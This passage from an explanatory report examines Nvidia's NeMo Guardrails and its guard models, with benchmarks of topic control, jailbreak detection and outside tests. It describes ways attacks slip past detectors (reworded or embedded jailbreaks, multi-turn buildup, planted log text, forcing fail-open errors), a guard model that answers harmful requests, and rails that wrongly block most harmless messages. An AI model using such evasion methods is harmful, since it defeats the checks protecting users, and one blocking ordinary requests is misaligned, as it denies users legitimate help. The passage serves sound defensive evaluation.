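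They also note that the data are mostly in English and that some categories, such as threats, have too few examples. Nvidia warns in its model card that an adversarial prompt can jailbreak the model and lead it to label unsafe content "safe", a weakness that self-checks also had.

### Topic control: conversations with interruptions

To keep conversations on topic, Nvidia trained a model that needs neither Colang nor canonical forms. According to Nvidia's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, the model receives instructions in ordinary English and the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, then replies "on-topic" or "off-topic". A bank could write, "Help customers with accounts, cards and loans. Do not discuss politics or recommend investments." The model should then classify the question about the opposition's savings tax as off-topic, even if nobody at the bank anticipated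 it. The instructions can also cover tone or the order of steps, and a message that breaks any of the rules counts as off-topic.

The base model is again Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, adapted with LoRA. The training data come from Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*. They had language models generate almost all of it, in four steps:

1. For each of nine fields, such as health, travel and banking, a model proposed 60 scenarios, for example booking a dental appointment.
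2. It wrote detailed instructions for an assistant in each scenario.
3. It wrote two complete conversations that followed the instructions, giving 1,080 in all.
4. It wrote several "distractors" for each conversation, which are messages that try to pull the assistant off its subject, and chose where to insert them.

The researchers made one version of the data with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model. Nvidia trained the released model on the Mixtral version because OpenAI's terms ruled out commercial use of the GPT-4 Turbo version.

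The final test was on banking, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. Two experts in dialogue systems wrote 100 distractors by hand for 20 banking conversations, and these were much harder than the machine-written ones. For a flight-booking conversation, a model might produce a request for a good book, while a person is more likely to ask about the best beaches near Miami just after the assistant has confirmed a flight there. Two thirds of the machine-written distractors just left the permitted subject, compared with a third of the human ones, which more often broke rules about tone or forbidden topics.

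| Model | Distractors caught | Proper messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the data | 81% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 16% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53% | 99.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 99.5% |

If a bank's customers sent 10,000 messages a day and 500 were off-topic, at these rates the model would correctly block about 405 messages and mistakenly block about 48. That is a far better ratio than any of Nvidia's self-checks achieved on rare harmful messages. The 81% comes from only 100 distractors, though, and its Wilson interval runs from about 72% to 87%. The tested model was also built on Llama 3, a slightly earlier version of the base that Nvidia used for the product.

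The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo may also overstate the advantage of Nvidia's model. Each model was told to answer distractors with a set apology, and the researchers identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry" or "related to the scenario". A general model that politely steered the customer back in its own words could therefore be marked as failing. Still, the untrained Llama model was scored the same way, and a fivefold improvement after training on about a thousand synthetic conversations is hard to explain by phrasing alone. Some of the gain must come from learning which messages to turn away, because the trained models still accepted nearly all the on-topic ones.

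Sreedhar and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the 2023 toolkit, considered plain English "more accessible and intuitive" than a special language such as Colang. It also takes less work, but the model's answer is a single label, so a developer investigating a mistake can't see which topic it recognised or which rules it applied. The model also doesn't supply the fixed reply or the next step of a script, so a bank that wants to walk customers through blocking a lost card still needs flows.

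Nvidia also added the topic data to the content-safety model's training, on the theory that deciding whether a message breaks a topic rule is much like deciding whether it breaks a safety rule. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on categories the model had not trained on. The F1 score rose from 0.90 to 0.94 for medical advice and from 0.72 to 0.75 for financial advice.

### Jailbreak detection: 768 numbers and 100 trees

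The third model takes 768 numbers as input instead of text. A separate embedding model, Snowflake's Arctic Embed M Long, computes these numbers from the user's message. The detector then returns a yes or no with a probability, according to Nvidia's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*.

The detector is a random forest, a standard method much older than language models that combines many decision trees. Each tree classifies an input through a series of tests on the numbers, such as whether the 412th is above 0.03. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training examples that don't hold for new data. A forest reduces this problem by training each tree on a random selection of the examples and the numbers, then combining the trees' results. Galinkin and Sablotny tried various sizes and settled on 100 trees, each with at most 20 tests in a row.

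They also tried the simpler approach of looking up the most similar stored prompts and copying their labels, as the Colang runtime does when it skips the language model. The best version caught more jailbreaks but blocked more than three times as many harmless prompts.

The random forest is so small that Nvidia's whole *NemoGuard-JailbreakDetect* repository takes up 4.82 megabytes. The forest runs on an ordinary processor, according to Nvidia's *Support Matrix*. The embedding model is larger and can use a graphics processor, but doesn't need one.

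For training and testing, Galinkin and Sablotny combined three collections into 17,085 examples, of which 1,580 (9%) were jailbreaks. Most came from a research project that had collected real-world prompts, including the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) role-play jailbreaks. Another 126 came from programs that generate attacks.

The detector was trained on fewer than 2,000 jailbreaks. Nvidia's tutorial for the release wrongly says that it learned from "17,000 known challenging and successful jailbreaks", and VentureBeat repeated the figure. That is more than ten times the number in the paper, most likely because somebody counted the harmless examples too. The model card lists a partly different set of collections, with about 1,850 jailbreaks.

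The results varied enormously between tests.

| Test set | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out fifth of the researchers' own data | 78% | 0.9% | 0.83 |
| JailbreakHub | 96% | 0.4% | 0.96 |
| ToxicChat | 19% | 0.2% | 0.28 |

Galinkin and Sablotny consider JailbreakHub the most realistic of the three, and its score is the only one on the model card. However, JailbreakHub comes from the same research project as most of the training data. If the forest had trained on four fifths of JailbreakHub's jailbreaks and classified them all correctly, but missed 22% of the rest, as it did on the held-out data, it would miss 4.4% overall. The published figure is 4.35%. The match could be a coincidence, but the 96% score probably measures how well the detector recognises jailbreaks from its training data. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial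 Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, likewise attribute the detector's strong result on the DAN prompts to its being optimised for them.

On ToxicChat, Nvidia's detector missed four in five jailbreaks. Meta's rival detector, PromptGuard, caught 81% and wrongly blocked 2%. Even so, Nvidia describes its own model in the documentation as the "best-known, publicly-available model" for the task. Galinkin and Sablotny note that some of ToxicChat's labels are wrong, but they found that the true number of jailbreaks is only slightly lower, too small a difference to explain the gap between the two detectors.

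The way a forest works suggests why it did so well on one set and so badly on another. Each tree divides the space of possible embeddings into boxes and labels each box according to the training examples that fell inside it. Two messages that tell the same role-play story in different words have similar embeddings and mostly land in the same boxes. The forest can therefore recognise a reworded version of a familiar jailbreak, which a list of banned phrases could not.

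The forest also puts a new kind of attack in one of its boxes, even if the attack barely resembles the examples there. Since 91% of the examples were harmless, the forest will probably classify most unfamiliar messages as harmless. This would explain why it missed many jailbreaks in ToxicChat but mistakenly blocked very few messages. The forest cannot infer that a message is a trick from what it asks the model to do.

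The embedding compresses a whole message into 768 numbers, so a two-line jailbreak inside a long letter of complaint might barely change them and escape detection. The detector also examines one message at a time, so it could miss an attacker who builds up a request over several turns without sending any single message that looks like a jailbreak.

For a bank, the detector's main advantage is its low false positive rate. If the bank received 10,000 messages a day, including 100 jailbreaks, the detector would catch between 19 and 96 of the jailbreaks, depending on which test's attacks they resembled, and would wrongly block between about 24 and 91 harmless messages. The older check based on length and perplexity would catch 31 and wrongly block 737. Galinkin and Sablotny also note that a forest takes little compute to retrain as attacks change. They cite a survey in which every earlier defence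 that researchers had tested eventually fell to attacks adapted to it, so the detector would need regular retraining.

### All three on 215 conversations

*Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes how Nvidia tested the three models together on its sample assistant, the ABC bot. The company wrote 215 test interactions, about a tenth of them with several turns, and specified what the bot should do in each. A language model then judged whether the bot had complied with the policies. Nvidia recommends running such a judge several times and having people review the cases where its judgments differ.

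The bot used Llama 3.1 70B, with general instructions and a collection of documents. In the fullest configuration, all three models checked the user's message, and the content-safety model also checked the answer.

| Rails | Policy violations detected | Average delay | Delay at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 s | 0.97 s |
| Content safety | 83.0% | 1.29 s | 1.38 s |
| Plus jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 s | 1.45 s |
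| Plus topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 s | 1.66 s |

The added delay of about half a second is modest given that the content-safety model runs twice. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, later releases reduced the work further by reusing the computation for the long list of categories, which is the same in every prompt, and by caching verdicts for repeated messages.

The improvement in detection is harder to interpret. Topic control contributed the most, nearly ten points, which suggests that many of the test messages were off-topic. A test with more jailbreaks or requests for harmful advice would have given a different total. Nvidia chose the messages itself and did not give a separate false positive rate in its post, so the bot could have turned away some reasonable questions despite the 98.9% figure.

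The post also compares the guard models with no rails, so it doesn't show whether they did better than self-checks, which a bank already using the toolkit would want to know. Galinkin and Sablotny made that comparison for jailbreaks, and the topic paper makes a similar one with GPT-4 Turbo. For content safety, Ghosh and colleagues compared their model only with other purpose-built guards.

Nvidia has described the gain in several ways. In the post, it calls the rise from 75% to 98.9% a 33% improvement. At the launch, it claimed "50% better protection", and its product page now advertises 1.4 times the compliance in one place and 1.5 times in another, with five rails. A 50% improvement on 75% would exceed 100%, so the larger figure must come from a different test. The gain looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of violations that got through fell from 25% to 1.1%.

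### A boundary that nobody can read

The bank's lawyers could read a whole Colang rule, or at least the question in a self-check. The content-safety model gives them only a category name, "S16: Fraud/Deception", which doesn't settle whether a customer may ask how cheque scams work. The answer depends on billions of weights, which Nvidia adjusted to fit the judgements of 12 annotators and three language models. The classifier gives every possible message a score, and the rule is an unwritten boundary where that score crosses a threshold. The jailbreak detector is small enough to print out in full, but the printout would contain only thousands of tests such as whether the 412th number is above 0.03.

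A classifier's mistakes are also harder to correct. If the Colang assistant refuses a customer who wants to set up a donation to a political party, a developer can add the customer's request as an example of an ordinary payment. If the jailbreak detector blocks the same customer, the developer can require a higher probability before blocking, which lets more jailbreaks through. The developer can also collect new examples and retrain the detector, but this may change how it classifies messages that had caused no complaints. Either way, the bank has to test the whole rail again, because developers can learn little about what the detector will do by reading it.

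In return, the bank gets broader coverage, since no developer could write flows for every way of asking about a forged payslip. A trained classifier makes most sense where the bank would accept roughly the same line as everyone else, as with violence or threats, and less sense for rules particular to the bank, such as what its staff may say about a competitor's mortgages.

### Later models, and policies in plain English

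Nvidia has since renamed the original content-safety model Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2. It released a multilingual successor, Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2025 and on its own site in October. The successor still uses Llama 3.1 8B as its base. Version 0.20 of the library added support for it, along with an option to detect the customer's language and refuse in that language.

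Another Nvidia model, *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, handles rules particular to one company. Developers can "bring their own safety policy" in writing, and the model applies it when classifying a message. A bank could allow explanations of how a scam works but prohibit help with carrying one out. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes two modes. With reasoning off, the model returns a quick verdict, which works well for the standard categories. With reasoning on, it writes out its reasons first, which takes longer but improves its performance on complicated or unfamiliar policies.

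Nvidia's *nemotron-3-content-safety* describes a version that also checks images. In June 2026 the company merged these abilities into one model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026). The model is based on Google's Gemma 3 4B, is half the size of the 2025 model, and accepts a prompt with an optional image, answer and written policy. According to a summary on labindex, it correctly classified 96.5% of a multilingual version of the Aegis test across 12 languages, and 88.8% of another multilingual set, RTP-LX. The higher score is on Nvidia's own kind of data, and neither score is comparable with the earlier model's F1 scores.

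The library has to extract a verdict from the guard model's text reply, so changing models has caused some problems. Version 0.24.1 fixed how it reads Nemotron 3.5's replies, according to Nvidia's *Release Notes*. Before version 0.24.0, the library could treat a reply it failed to read as a passed check, much as the first output self-check had treated an empty reply as approval.

With written policies, the bank's lawyers again have something to review, and a developer can use the model's stated reasons to start investigating when it blocks the wrong customer. But a model still interprets the policy for each message, and its stated reasons are generated text that may not accurately describe how it reached the verdict. The bank would still have to test the policy on a few thousand of its own messages to find out which ones the model blocks.

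## Who uses the toolkit, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia tested its guard models on a sample assistant for a fictional company, so the results can't show how the rails behave with real customers. Several companies have said they use the toolkit, most of them in Nvidia's own announcements, which contain a lot of praise and very little detail.

### Companies that Nvidia has named

The first was Zapier, whose software connects other companies' programs to automate office work. In Cohen's April 2023 launch announcement, Zapier's lead product manager for AI, Reid Robinson, welcomed "NVIDIA's proactive approach" but didn't say that Zapier was using the toolkit, so his endorsement is weak evidence of use. SiliconANGLE reported only that the toolkit worked with Zapier.

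The home-improvement chain Lowe's is a better case. In a 2024 press release, Nvidia listed it as "exploring" several Nvidia AI products and as using NeMo Guardrails to make its generative AI platform safer. In the January 2025 announcement of the three guard models, Chandhu Nair, a Lowe's vice president, referred to "recent deployments". Lowe's gives its store staff AI tools for answering customers' product questions, and Nair said the toolkit keeps the answers relevant and appropriate. Staff have less reason than the public to attack the assistant, though, so even a smooth deployment at Lowe's would be weak evidence of how well the toolkit would resist jailbreaks at a bank.

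Nvidia's 2025 announcement also quoted two companies that build the toolkit into products for other businesses. Amdocs, which sells software to phone and media companies, was adding the toolkit to amAIz, its generative AI platform. Cerence AI makes voice assistants for cars and uses the toolkit to filter out harmful or unpleasant requests. Cerence executive Nils Schanz also said the toolkit helps the company provide "hallucination-free responses". Nvidia's own tests don't support such a strong claim, since even the best fact-checkers missed 7% of unsupported answers.

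The outsourcing and consulting firms TaskUs, Tech Mahindra and Wipro were integrating the toolkit into what they sell to clients. Nvidia did not name the clients.

The announcement gives no results for any of these companies, such as how many conversations the rails checked or how many customers they wrongly turned away. Nvidia also chose whom to quote, and it was unlikely to include a company that had tried the toolkit and dropped it.

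### Thoughtworks' recommendation

Thoughtworks, a consultancy that builds software for other companies, has no such stake in the toolkit's reputation. It rates tools in its *Technology Radar*, partly on its own teams' experience. It rates a tool "Assess" if it is worth exploring, "Trial" if it is worth using on a project that can bear some risk, and "Adopt" if Thoughtworks recommends it.

Thoughtworks (2025) moved NeMo Guardrails through all three ratings in 19 months. In April 2024 it chose "Assess" because its teams liked the programmable rules and could add the toolkit to existing applications without rewriting much code. In April 2025 it changed the rating to "Trial", citing "significant adoption across our teams" and more use in production. It also listed new features, including the three guard models, better documentation and the ability to check an answer while the model is still writing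 it. It changed the rating to "Adopt" in November 2025. By then, its teams were using the toolkit in everything from simple chatbots to complex agents, programs in which a model decides what steps to take and which tools to call.

The toolkit is not in the current edition, but this isn't a downgrade. Thoughtworks says it lacks the time to keep reviewing older entries.

The Thoughtworks ratings are the best independent evidence that developers use the toolkit for real work, but weaker evidence that the rails protect anyone. Consultants can easily tell whether a tool is pleasant to install and fits into a client's software. However, a rail that misses most jailbreaks may be just as easy to install as one that catches them. Thoughtworks named no clients and published no error rates with its ratings.

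### Red Hat's banking agent

Red Hat sells OpenShift AI, a platform for running AI models on a company's own servers or in the cloud. According to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the platform includes the toolkit, and customers don't need an Nvidia subscription. Researchers at IBM, which owns Red Hat, criticised the toolkit in 2025 when presenting their own guardrail system.

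*Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026) uses a bank's customer-service agent as an example. The agent is built with LangGraph, an open-source framework, and can call tools and follow a system prompt. Etikala warns that without guardrails it might explain how to commit cheque fraud, reply to profanity or help a customer bake a chocolate cake.

Etikala's solution is to put a proxy in front of the model. An agent normally sends each request straight to the model's network address. If the bank instead gives the agent the address of a guardrails service that accepts requests in the same format, the agent's code can stay the same. According to Red Hat's documentation, its version of the service runs the input rails, forwards the message to the model if it passes, runs the output rails on the answer, and sends the agent either the answer or a refusal.

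Because the proxy handles every request, programmers can't leave a gap by forgetting to call a check. But agents often call the model several times to answer one question, for instance to choose a tool and then to explain what the tool returned. With a self-check on both input and output, three requests from the agent could become nine model calls.

Red Hat warns that its chat service is "not a transparent proxy" and may change or drop parts of a request or an answer, depending on the configuration. An agent's request includes a list of the tools it can use, and if the service dropped that list, the bank's agent could no longer look up a balance. For agents that call tools, Red Hat suggests using a separate service that only checks text. The application sends the message there, calls the model directly, and then sends the answer to be checked. This takes more programming than using a proxy.

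Red Hat can also apply rails at a gateway that carries the tool calls of many agents. The bank could then write one rule about account lookups for all its agents.

Red Hat's sample settings show how easily a rail can annoy customers. Its quickstart blocks any message containing a person's name, an email address, a phone number or a word such as "password", so the service in its demonstration rejects "My name is John Smith". A bank that copied these settings would turn away Ana Ruiz if she introduced herself before asking about withdrawal fees, and anyone who wrote "I forgot my password". Masking the name instead, as in the earlier configuration for Ana's bank, would let her question through.

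Another Red Hat sample, a self-check, has a ten-point policy much like Nvidia's longer prompt, which Nvidia found overly defensive in a test.

These samples are for teaching, and Red Hat does not suggest deploying them untested. *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Geada, 2026) is the last in a three-part series in which developers design their rails on their own machine, test them on large public datasets and then deploy them.

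Other companies have built on the toolkit. DataRobot's library for moderating model output installs it automatically, and TrueFoundry's gateway, which sits between a company's applications and its models, can call the toolkit's self-checks. These products show that software companies expect demand for the toolkit, but their customers may never turn the rails on.

### Security companies that plug into the toolkit

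Many security companies sell their own checks, and the toolkit can call them as rails. A bank might use Nvidia's model for topic control, another company's service to detect jailbreaks, and NeMo Guardrails to set when each one runs.

In its 2025 announcement, Nvidia mentioned ActiveFence, which filters harmful content, and Fiddler, which monitors AI applications. That September, *Guardrails v0.16.0* (2025) added connections to Pangea's AI Guard and to Guardrails AI, a separate company. *Guardrails v0.18.0* added one to Cisco AI Defense in November. The toolkit also connects to Trend Micro's checks.

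Customers can add Cisco's checks to Nvidia's framework. In 2024 Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, whose researchers had got past the toolkit's rails in 2023 and advised clients to avoid it. The integration doesn't mean Cisco has withdrawn that criticism, and it fits Robust Intelligence's original view that the rails needed strengthening.

F5, which sells network security products, began supplying rails to NeMo Guardrails in version 0.24.0. Its AI Guardrails can work without Nvidia's toolkit, so it is also an alternative to it. In an example from Red Hat, AI Guardrails inspects the traffic of a chat assistant that answers from documents.

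A rail that depends on an outside service needs a rule for when that service fails. According to Nvidia's release notes, developers using F5's check can choose to "fail open", which lets the message through unchecked, or "fail closed", which blocks it. If a bank receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the service is down 0.1% of the time, the outage affects about 100 messages a day. Failing open lets about one harmful message through, while failing closed blocks about 99 harmless ones.

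TrueFoundry recommends setting the toolkit's self-checks to ignore errors, so they fail open, letting requests through when a check hits an error. That is reasonable if errors are random, but riskier if an attacker can cause them, for example by overloading the service, and so choose when the check is off. A bank might fail open on questions about opening hours but fail closed on anything that moves money.

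### What is free and what costs money

The library's licence lets a bank use it commercially without paying Nvidia. The bank still pays for the models its rails use, whether it rents them or runs them on its own machines, and it has to find its own technical support.

Nvidia earns money from packaging and support. At the 2023 launch, Nvidia already offered NeMo as a supported package within AI Enterprise, its paid software subscription. It later added a NeMo Guardrails microservice, which runs the rails as a separate service that several applications can share. SiliconANGLE reported in April 2025 that Nvidia was promoting its microservices for their security, stability and support.

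Nvidia offers the microservice free for research, development and testing, according to its product page. It also hosts models that developers can try online, but its terms forbid using them in production. A bank that builds a prototype assistant on these models has to make other arrangements before opening it to customers, such as buying Nvidia's supported version, running an open model itself or using another supplier's model.

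Nvidia's documentation describes the free library as the package for developers "building and testing guardrails", which suggests that Nvidia would like companies to use the microservices in production. The licence doesn't require this, and a bank that already pays for OpenShift AI gets the toolkit through Red Hat.

### Five million downloads

Developers and automated systems had downloaded the library 5,299,201 times by 3 December 2026, including 479,164 times in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* page. The site's breakdown by version adds up to about 1.48 million downloads over the last quarter, or 28% of the total since 2023, so downloads have been rising.

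Downloads are a poor measure of how many companies use the library, because the count includes automated builds. Many software teams have a server that reinstalls every component whenever a programmer changes the code. One that did this 20 times a day would add 600 downloads a month, and about 800 such servers could account for the whole monthly figure. Anyone who installs DataRobot's library also adds to the count, even if they don't know about NeMo Guardrails.

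The count can also be too low. A bank might download the library once, store a copy on its own network and use that copy to serve millions of customers.

About 27,500 of the last quarter's downloads were still of version 0.11.0, which came out before Nvidia connected the library to its guard models. Some of these downloads may come from forgotten build servers, but any live assistant on that version is missing nearly two years of fixes.

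Nvidia publishes the code on GitHub, where the project had 6,429 stars and 727 forks in mid-June 2026, according to GitPedia's *Guardrails*. An undated profile, beam's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, gives about 7,200 stars and 845 forks. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the code, which may never be changed. Fork counts are sometimes artificially inflated, according to the Linux Foundation's page on the project. The usage reports that Nvidia added to the library in 2026 may eventually measure use better, since they count running copies.

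A bank could not judge from these numbers whether the rails block the right messages. It would need figures from a live service, and neither Nvidia's list of users nor Thoughtworks' ratings include block rates, counts of mistaken blocks or incidents. Red Hat's banking agent is a demonstration with no customers.

Even a block rate alone would help. If a bank's rails blocked 3% of messages and only 1% of all messages were harmful, at least two thirds of the blocks would be mistakes. To find harmful messages that got through, staff would have to read a sample of the allowed messages.

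### Nvidia's changing advice on production use

For about two years, Nvidia advised against using the library in production. It released the first beta version, 0.6.0, in December 2023. In autumn 2025, on the project page for version 0.17.0, Nvidia still warned of possible "instability and unexpected behavior" and wrote, "We currently do not recommend deploying this beta version in a production setting."

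By then Nvidia had been publicising deployments at Lowe's for months, and Thoughtworks had reported use in production. Some of those companies may have been using Nvidia's supported version, which the warning about the free library might not cover. Nair didn't say which version Lowe's used. Other developers evidently either judged the beta good enough or didn't read the warning.

By mid-2026 Nvidia had removed the statement discouraging live use. On its project page, Nvidia now says only that the supplied rails might not suit every live application, and tells developers to make sure the rails meet their industry's requirements and to deal with unforeseen misuse. Nvidia's *Guardrails Library* adds that developers need to evaluate and adapt the sample self-check prompts before using them in production.

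The software is also still changing quickly. As of early December 2026, the latest version was 0.25.0, released on 19 November. Version 0.24.0 had made six changes that could break existing applications. It also fixed a fault in the library's check-only service, which had been reporting a pass when a developer requested a type of rail that could not run on the messages supplied, so a bank relying on the service could have seen a pass for a check that never ran.

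## 2025 and 2026: outside tests of resistance to jailbreaks

Companies that use the toolkit haven't published error rates, but researchers outside Nvidia have, and their results vary widely. The toolkit wrongly blocked about one harmless message in a thousand in one test from 2026, but almost every harmless message in another.

Part of the reason is that testers use the name "NeMo Guardrails" for three different things. Some mean dialogue rails written in Colang. Others mean self-checks, which are only as good as the judging model the tester picks. A third group runs one of Nvidia's guard models without the library. A poor score for one of these is weak evidence about the other two. For example, a bank that screens messages with Nvidia's guard models learns little from a test of a self-check that used a small model from 2023.

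The outside tests since 2025 mostly cover self-checks and guard models. Dialogue rails have had the least attention, although they added more protection than self-checks in Nvidia's own scan of the ABC bot.

### The security, efficiency and utility framework

In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) complained that most tests count the attacks a guardrail stops and ignore its drawbacks. They proposed using five measures to judge guardrails on security, efficiency and utility together.

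Two of the measures concern security. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past both the guardrail and the model's own training and produce a harmful answer. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. The pass guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through, whatever the model does next, so it equals one minus the detection rate. If a customer disguises a request for a forged payslip and the bank's input check misses it, but the model refuses, the attempt counts toward the pass guardrail rate but not the attack success rate.

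Efficiency covers delay and memory. If *T* is the average response time,

extra delay = *T*(guardrail and model) − *T*(model alone).

The extra memory is calculated by the same subtraction, using the peak GPU memory each set-up needs. The extra delay can be negative because when an input check blocks a message, the model spends no time answering it.

The researchers measured utility as the false positive rate on 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful.

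They tested nine guardrails in 13 set-ups against nine kinds of attack. None of the guardrails was Nvidia's, although they listed NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's content-safety models and its jailbreak detector in a table that classifies guardrails by design. The paper therefore provides a way to measure guardrails and some figures for rival products, but no score for the toolkit. *SelfGrader* (2026), which presents a newer jailbreak detector, reuses the paper's metrics of success, pass and false positive rates.

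One measure is not enough to compare the rival guardrails. Without a guardrail, Llama 3 8B, the main model under attack, gave harmful answers to 23.7% of the attacks. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, cut this to 13.5%, the best result, but it needed the most memory and was among the slowest. One version of SelfDefend, another guardrail, added almost no delay but wrongly blocked 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts.

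Wang and colleagues also averaged the five measures into one score, and Meta's PromptGuard came first. It is small and fast, but it let 59.7% of the attacks through. The average gives memory use as much weight as missed attacks, but most banks would give missed attacks more.

### Self-checks in other people's hands

The most detailed outside test of a self-check comes from IBM. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences, including an input rail they called "NeMo inspired". They took the prompt from Nvidia's introductory guide, added instructions, and moved part of the prompt after the user's message. They used Vicuna-13b-v1.5, an open model from 2023, as the judge.

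The main test set had 1,844 harmful messages and 9,543 harmless ones. The rail caught 84.7% of the harmful messages with a precision of 0.311, so it also wrongly blocked about 3,460 harmless ones, or 36%. On a second set, with 376 harmful messages and 10,327 harmless ones, it blocked a larger share of the harmless messages (about 63%) than of the harmful ones (51.9%).

Without the rail, Vicuna refused 63.7% of the harmful messages in the main set and about 5% of the harmless ones. Adding the rail blocked 21 more of every hundred harmful messages, but also 31 more of every hundred harmless ones.

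IBM has its own product in the comparison, the guard model Granite Guardian 3.0. It caught 91.6% of the harmful messages in the main set and wrongly blocked about 2% of the harmless ones, far better than the rail. IBM's researchers also chose the judging model and rewrote the prompt, so Nvidia could fairly say that this was not its rail. But the rail's 36% is believable, because it is very close to the figure of about 35% that Nvidia measured in 2024 with its own longer prompt on ToxicChat.

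A test on security logs had almost the opposite result. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) examines a language model that reads records of activity on a company's computers, where an attacker can plant text to mislead it. The researchers put the model behind a NeMo Guardrails proxy with the default rails and deliberately did not adjust the prompts to suit their attacks. Without the proxy, the model handled 50 of 200 hostile entries correctly. With it, the input rail caught 189, or 94.5%, and wrongly blocked one harmless entry, a false positive rate of 0.1%.

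Differences in the harmless messages probably account for much of the difference between the two tests' results. Software writes most log entries in a few fixed formats, and they rarely look like requests. People write to chatbots about everything from medicines to film plots, and some of what they write sounds alarming. Messages from a bank's customers are much more like IBM's harmless messages than like the logs.

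The proxy also raised the median time for an entry from 0.31 seconds to 14.14, because an entry that passed the rails needed three model calls in a row, each much longer than the original one. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, the blogger zihaoliu tested the toolkit on an email assistant and measured a median of only 443 extra milliseconds. That was 6.8% of the total, a difference small enough to be chance. The percentage implies that the assistant already took about six and a half seconds, so its users would hardly have noticed a delay that would be noticeable in a 0.31-second reply.

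The blog post also shows how easily the three meanings of the name are confused. It describes rails that compare messages with known conversational flows, as dialogue rails do, but it divides each request into an input check, an answer and an output check, as self-checks do.

The strangest results are in Wizwand's *Safety Guardrail Classification on 630-scenario real-world benchmark (independent set)*, a public listing dated May 2026. NeMo Guardrails, using the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, missed no harmful scenarios but wrongly blocked 98.4% of the harmless ones. Without the toolkit, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1.7% of the harmful scenarios and wrongly blocked 3.2% of the harmless ones. The listing doesn't specify which rails ran. Its top entry is AgentTrust, a competing guardrail.

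### Nvidia's guard models

Abouzaid and colleagues used Nvidia's jailbreak detector, the small random forest from January 2025, as a baseline for their own defence. They ran it on three public datasets.

The detector caught 96.4% of 1,405 role-play jailbreaks in the DAN collection, which overlaps with its training data. It caught 85.6% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. On SafeGuard, a set of 10,296 messages for testing prompt-injection detectors, it caught only 21.3% of the attacks, while the researchers' best hybrid defence caught 90.4%.

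The DAN and AdvBench tests contained no harmless messages, so they give no false positive rate. SafeGuard does contain them, but the published figures for Nvidia's detector are inconsistent. The detector is reported to catch 21.3% of attacks and have an F1 score of 47.6, but at that catch rate it couldn't score above 35.1 even if it never blocked a harmless message. The text also describes the detector as catching many attacks but raising many false alarms, which contradicts the 21.3%. The result is evidence that the detector did badly on prompt injection, but it doesn't show whether the main problem was missed attacks or false alarms.

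Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, found that altered prompts could evade the detectors they tested, among them Nvidia's.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts, including Nvidia's content-safety model, Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3. Nvidia's model caught 44.8% of the harmful prompts and correctly allowed 89.8% of the harmless ones. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, caught 82.0% and allowed 91.2%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B caught 21.8%.

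Young scored a reply as wrong if the software couldn't find a verdict in it, so Nvidia's false positive rate was at most 10.2%. In 13.6% of its replies, Nvidia's model answered the user's request instead of classifying it. Young calls this "helpful mode" and warns that it turns a defence into a way of attacking. Wang and colleagues saw no similar behaviour when they sent 203 prompt injections to the language-model guardrails in their study, which did not include Nvidia's.

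A bank that runs the guard model through NeMo Guardrails faces a narrower risk. The model's reply goes to the library, so the customer would not see the harmful text. But before version 0.24.0, the library could let the original message through if it found no verdict in the reply.

Two further comparisons come from companies that work with Nvidia. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with Nvidia, compares several Nemotron models with rivals from Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI. Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts, and the firm reported how often it missed unsafe prompts, how often it flagged safe ones, and how long it took. The benchmark tested only user messages, so the results don't apply to output rails.

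In October 2026, Geada, Misiura and Cyril compared Red Hat's guardrails with a product called Jev decision models on safety, cost and delay (*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*). Red Hat says it has partnered with Nvidia to develop and support the toolkit (*developing llm guardrail configs locally with nemo guardrails*, 2026), so this comparison is less independent than a university's.

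### The results side by side

The rows below come from tests that used different attacks and different harmless messages, so they can't be ranked against one another. For a fairer comparison, the last column shows another system's result on the same messages.

| Tester | What ran | Attacks | Attacks caught | Harmless messages blocked | Same messages, other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues | Modified self-check, Vicuna-13b | Main set | 84.7% | about 36% | Vicuna alone: 63.7% caught, about 5% blocked |
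| Zizzo and colleagues | Same | Second set | 51.9% | about 63% | Vicuna alone: 45.7% caught, about 9% blocked |
| *Constrained-Action AI Remediation* | Default rails as a proxy | Text planted in logs | 94.5% | 0.1% | Model alone: 25.0% caught, none blocked |
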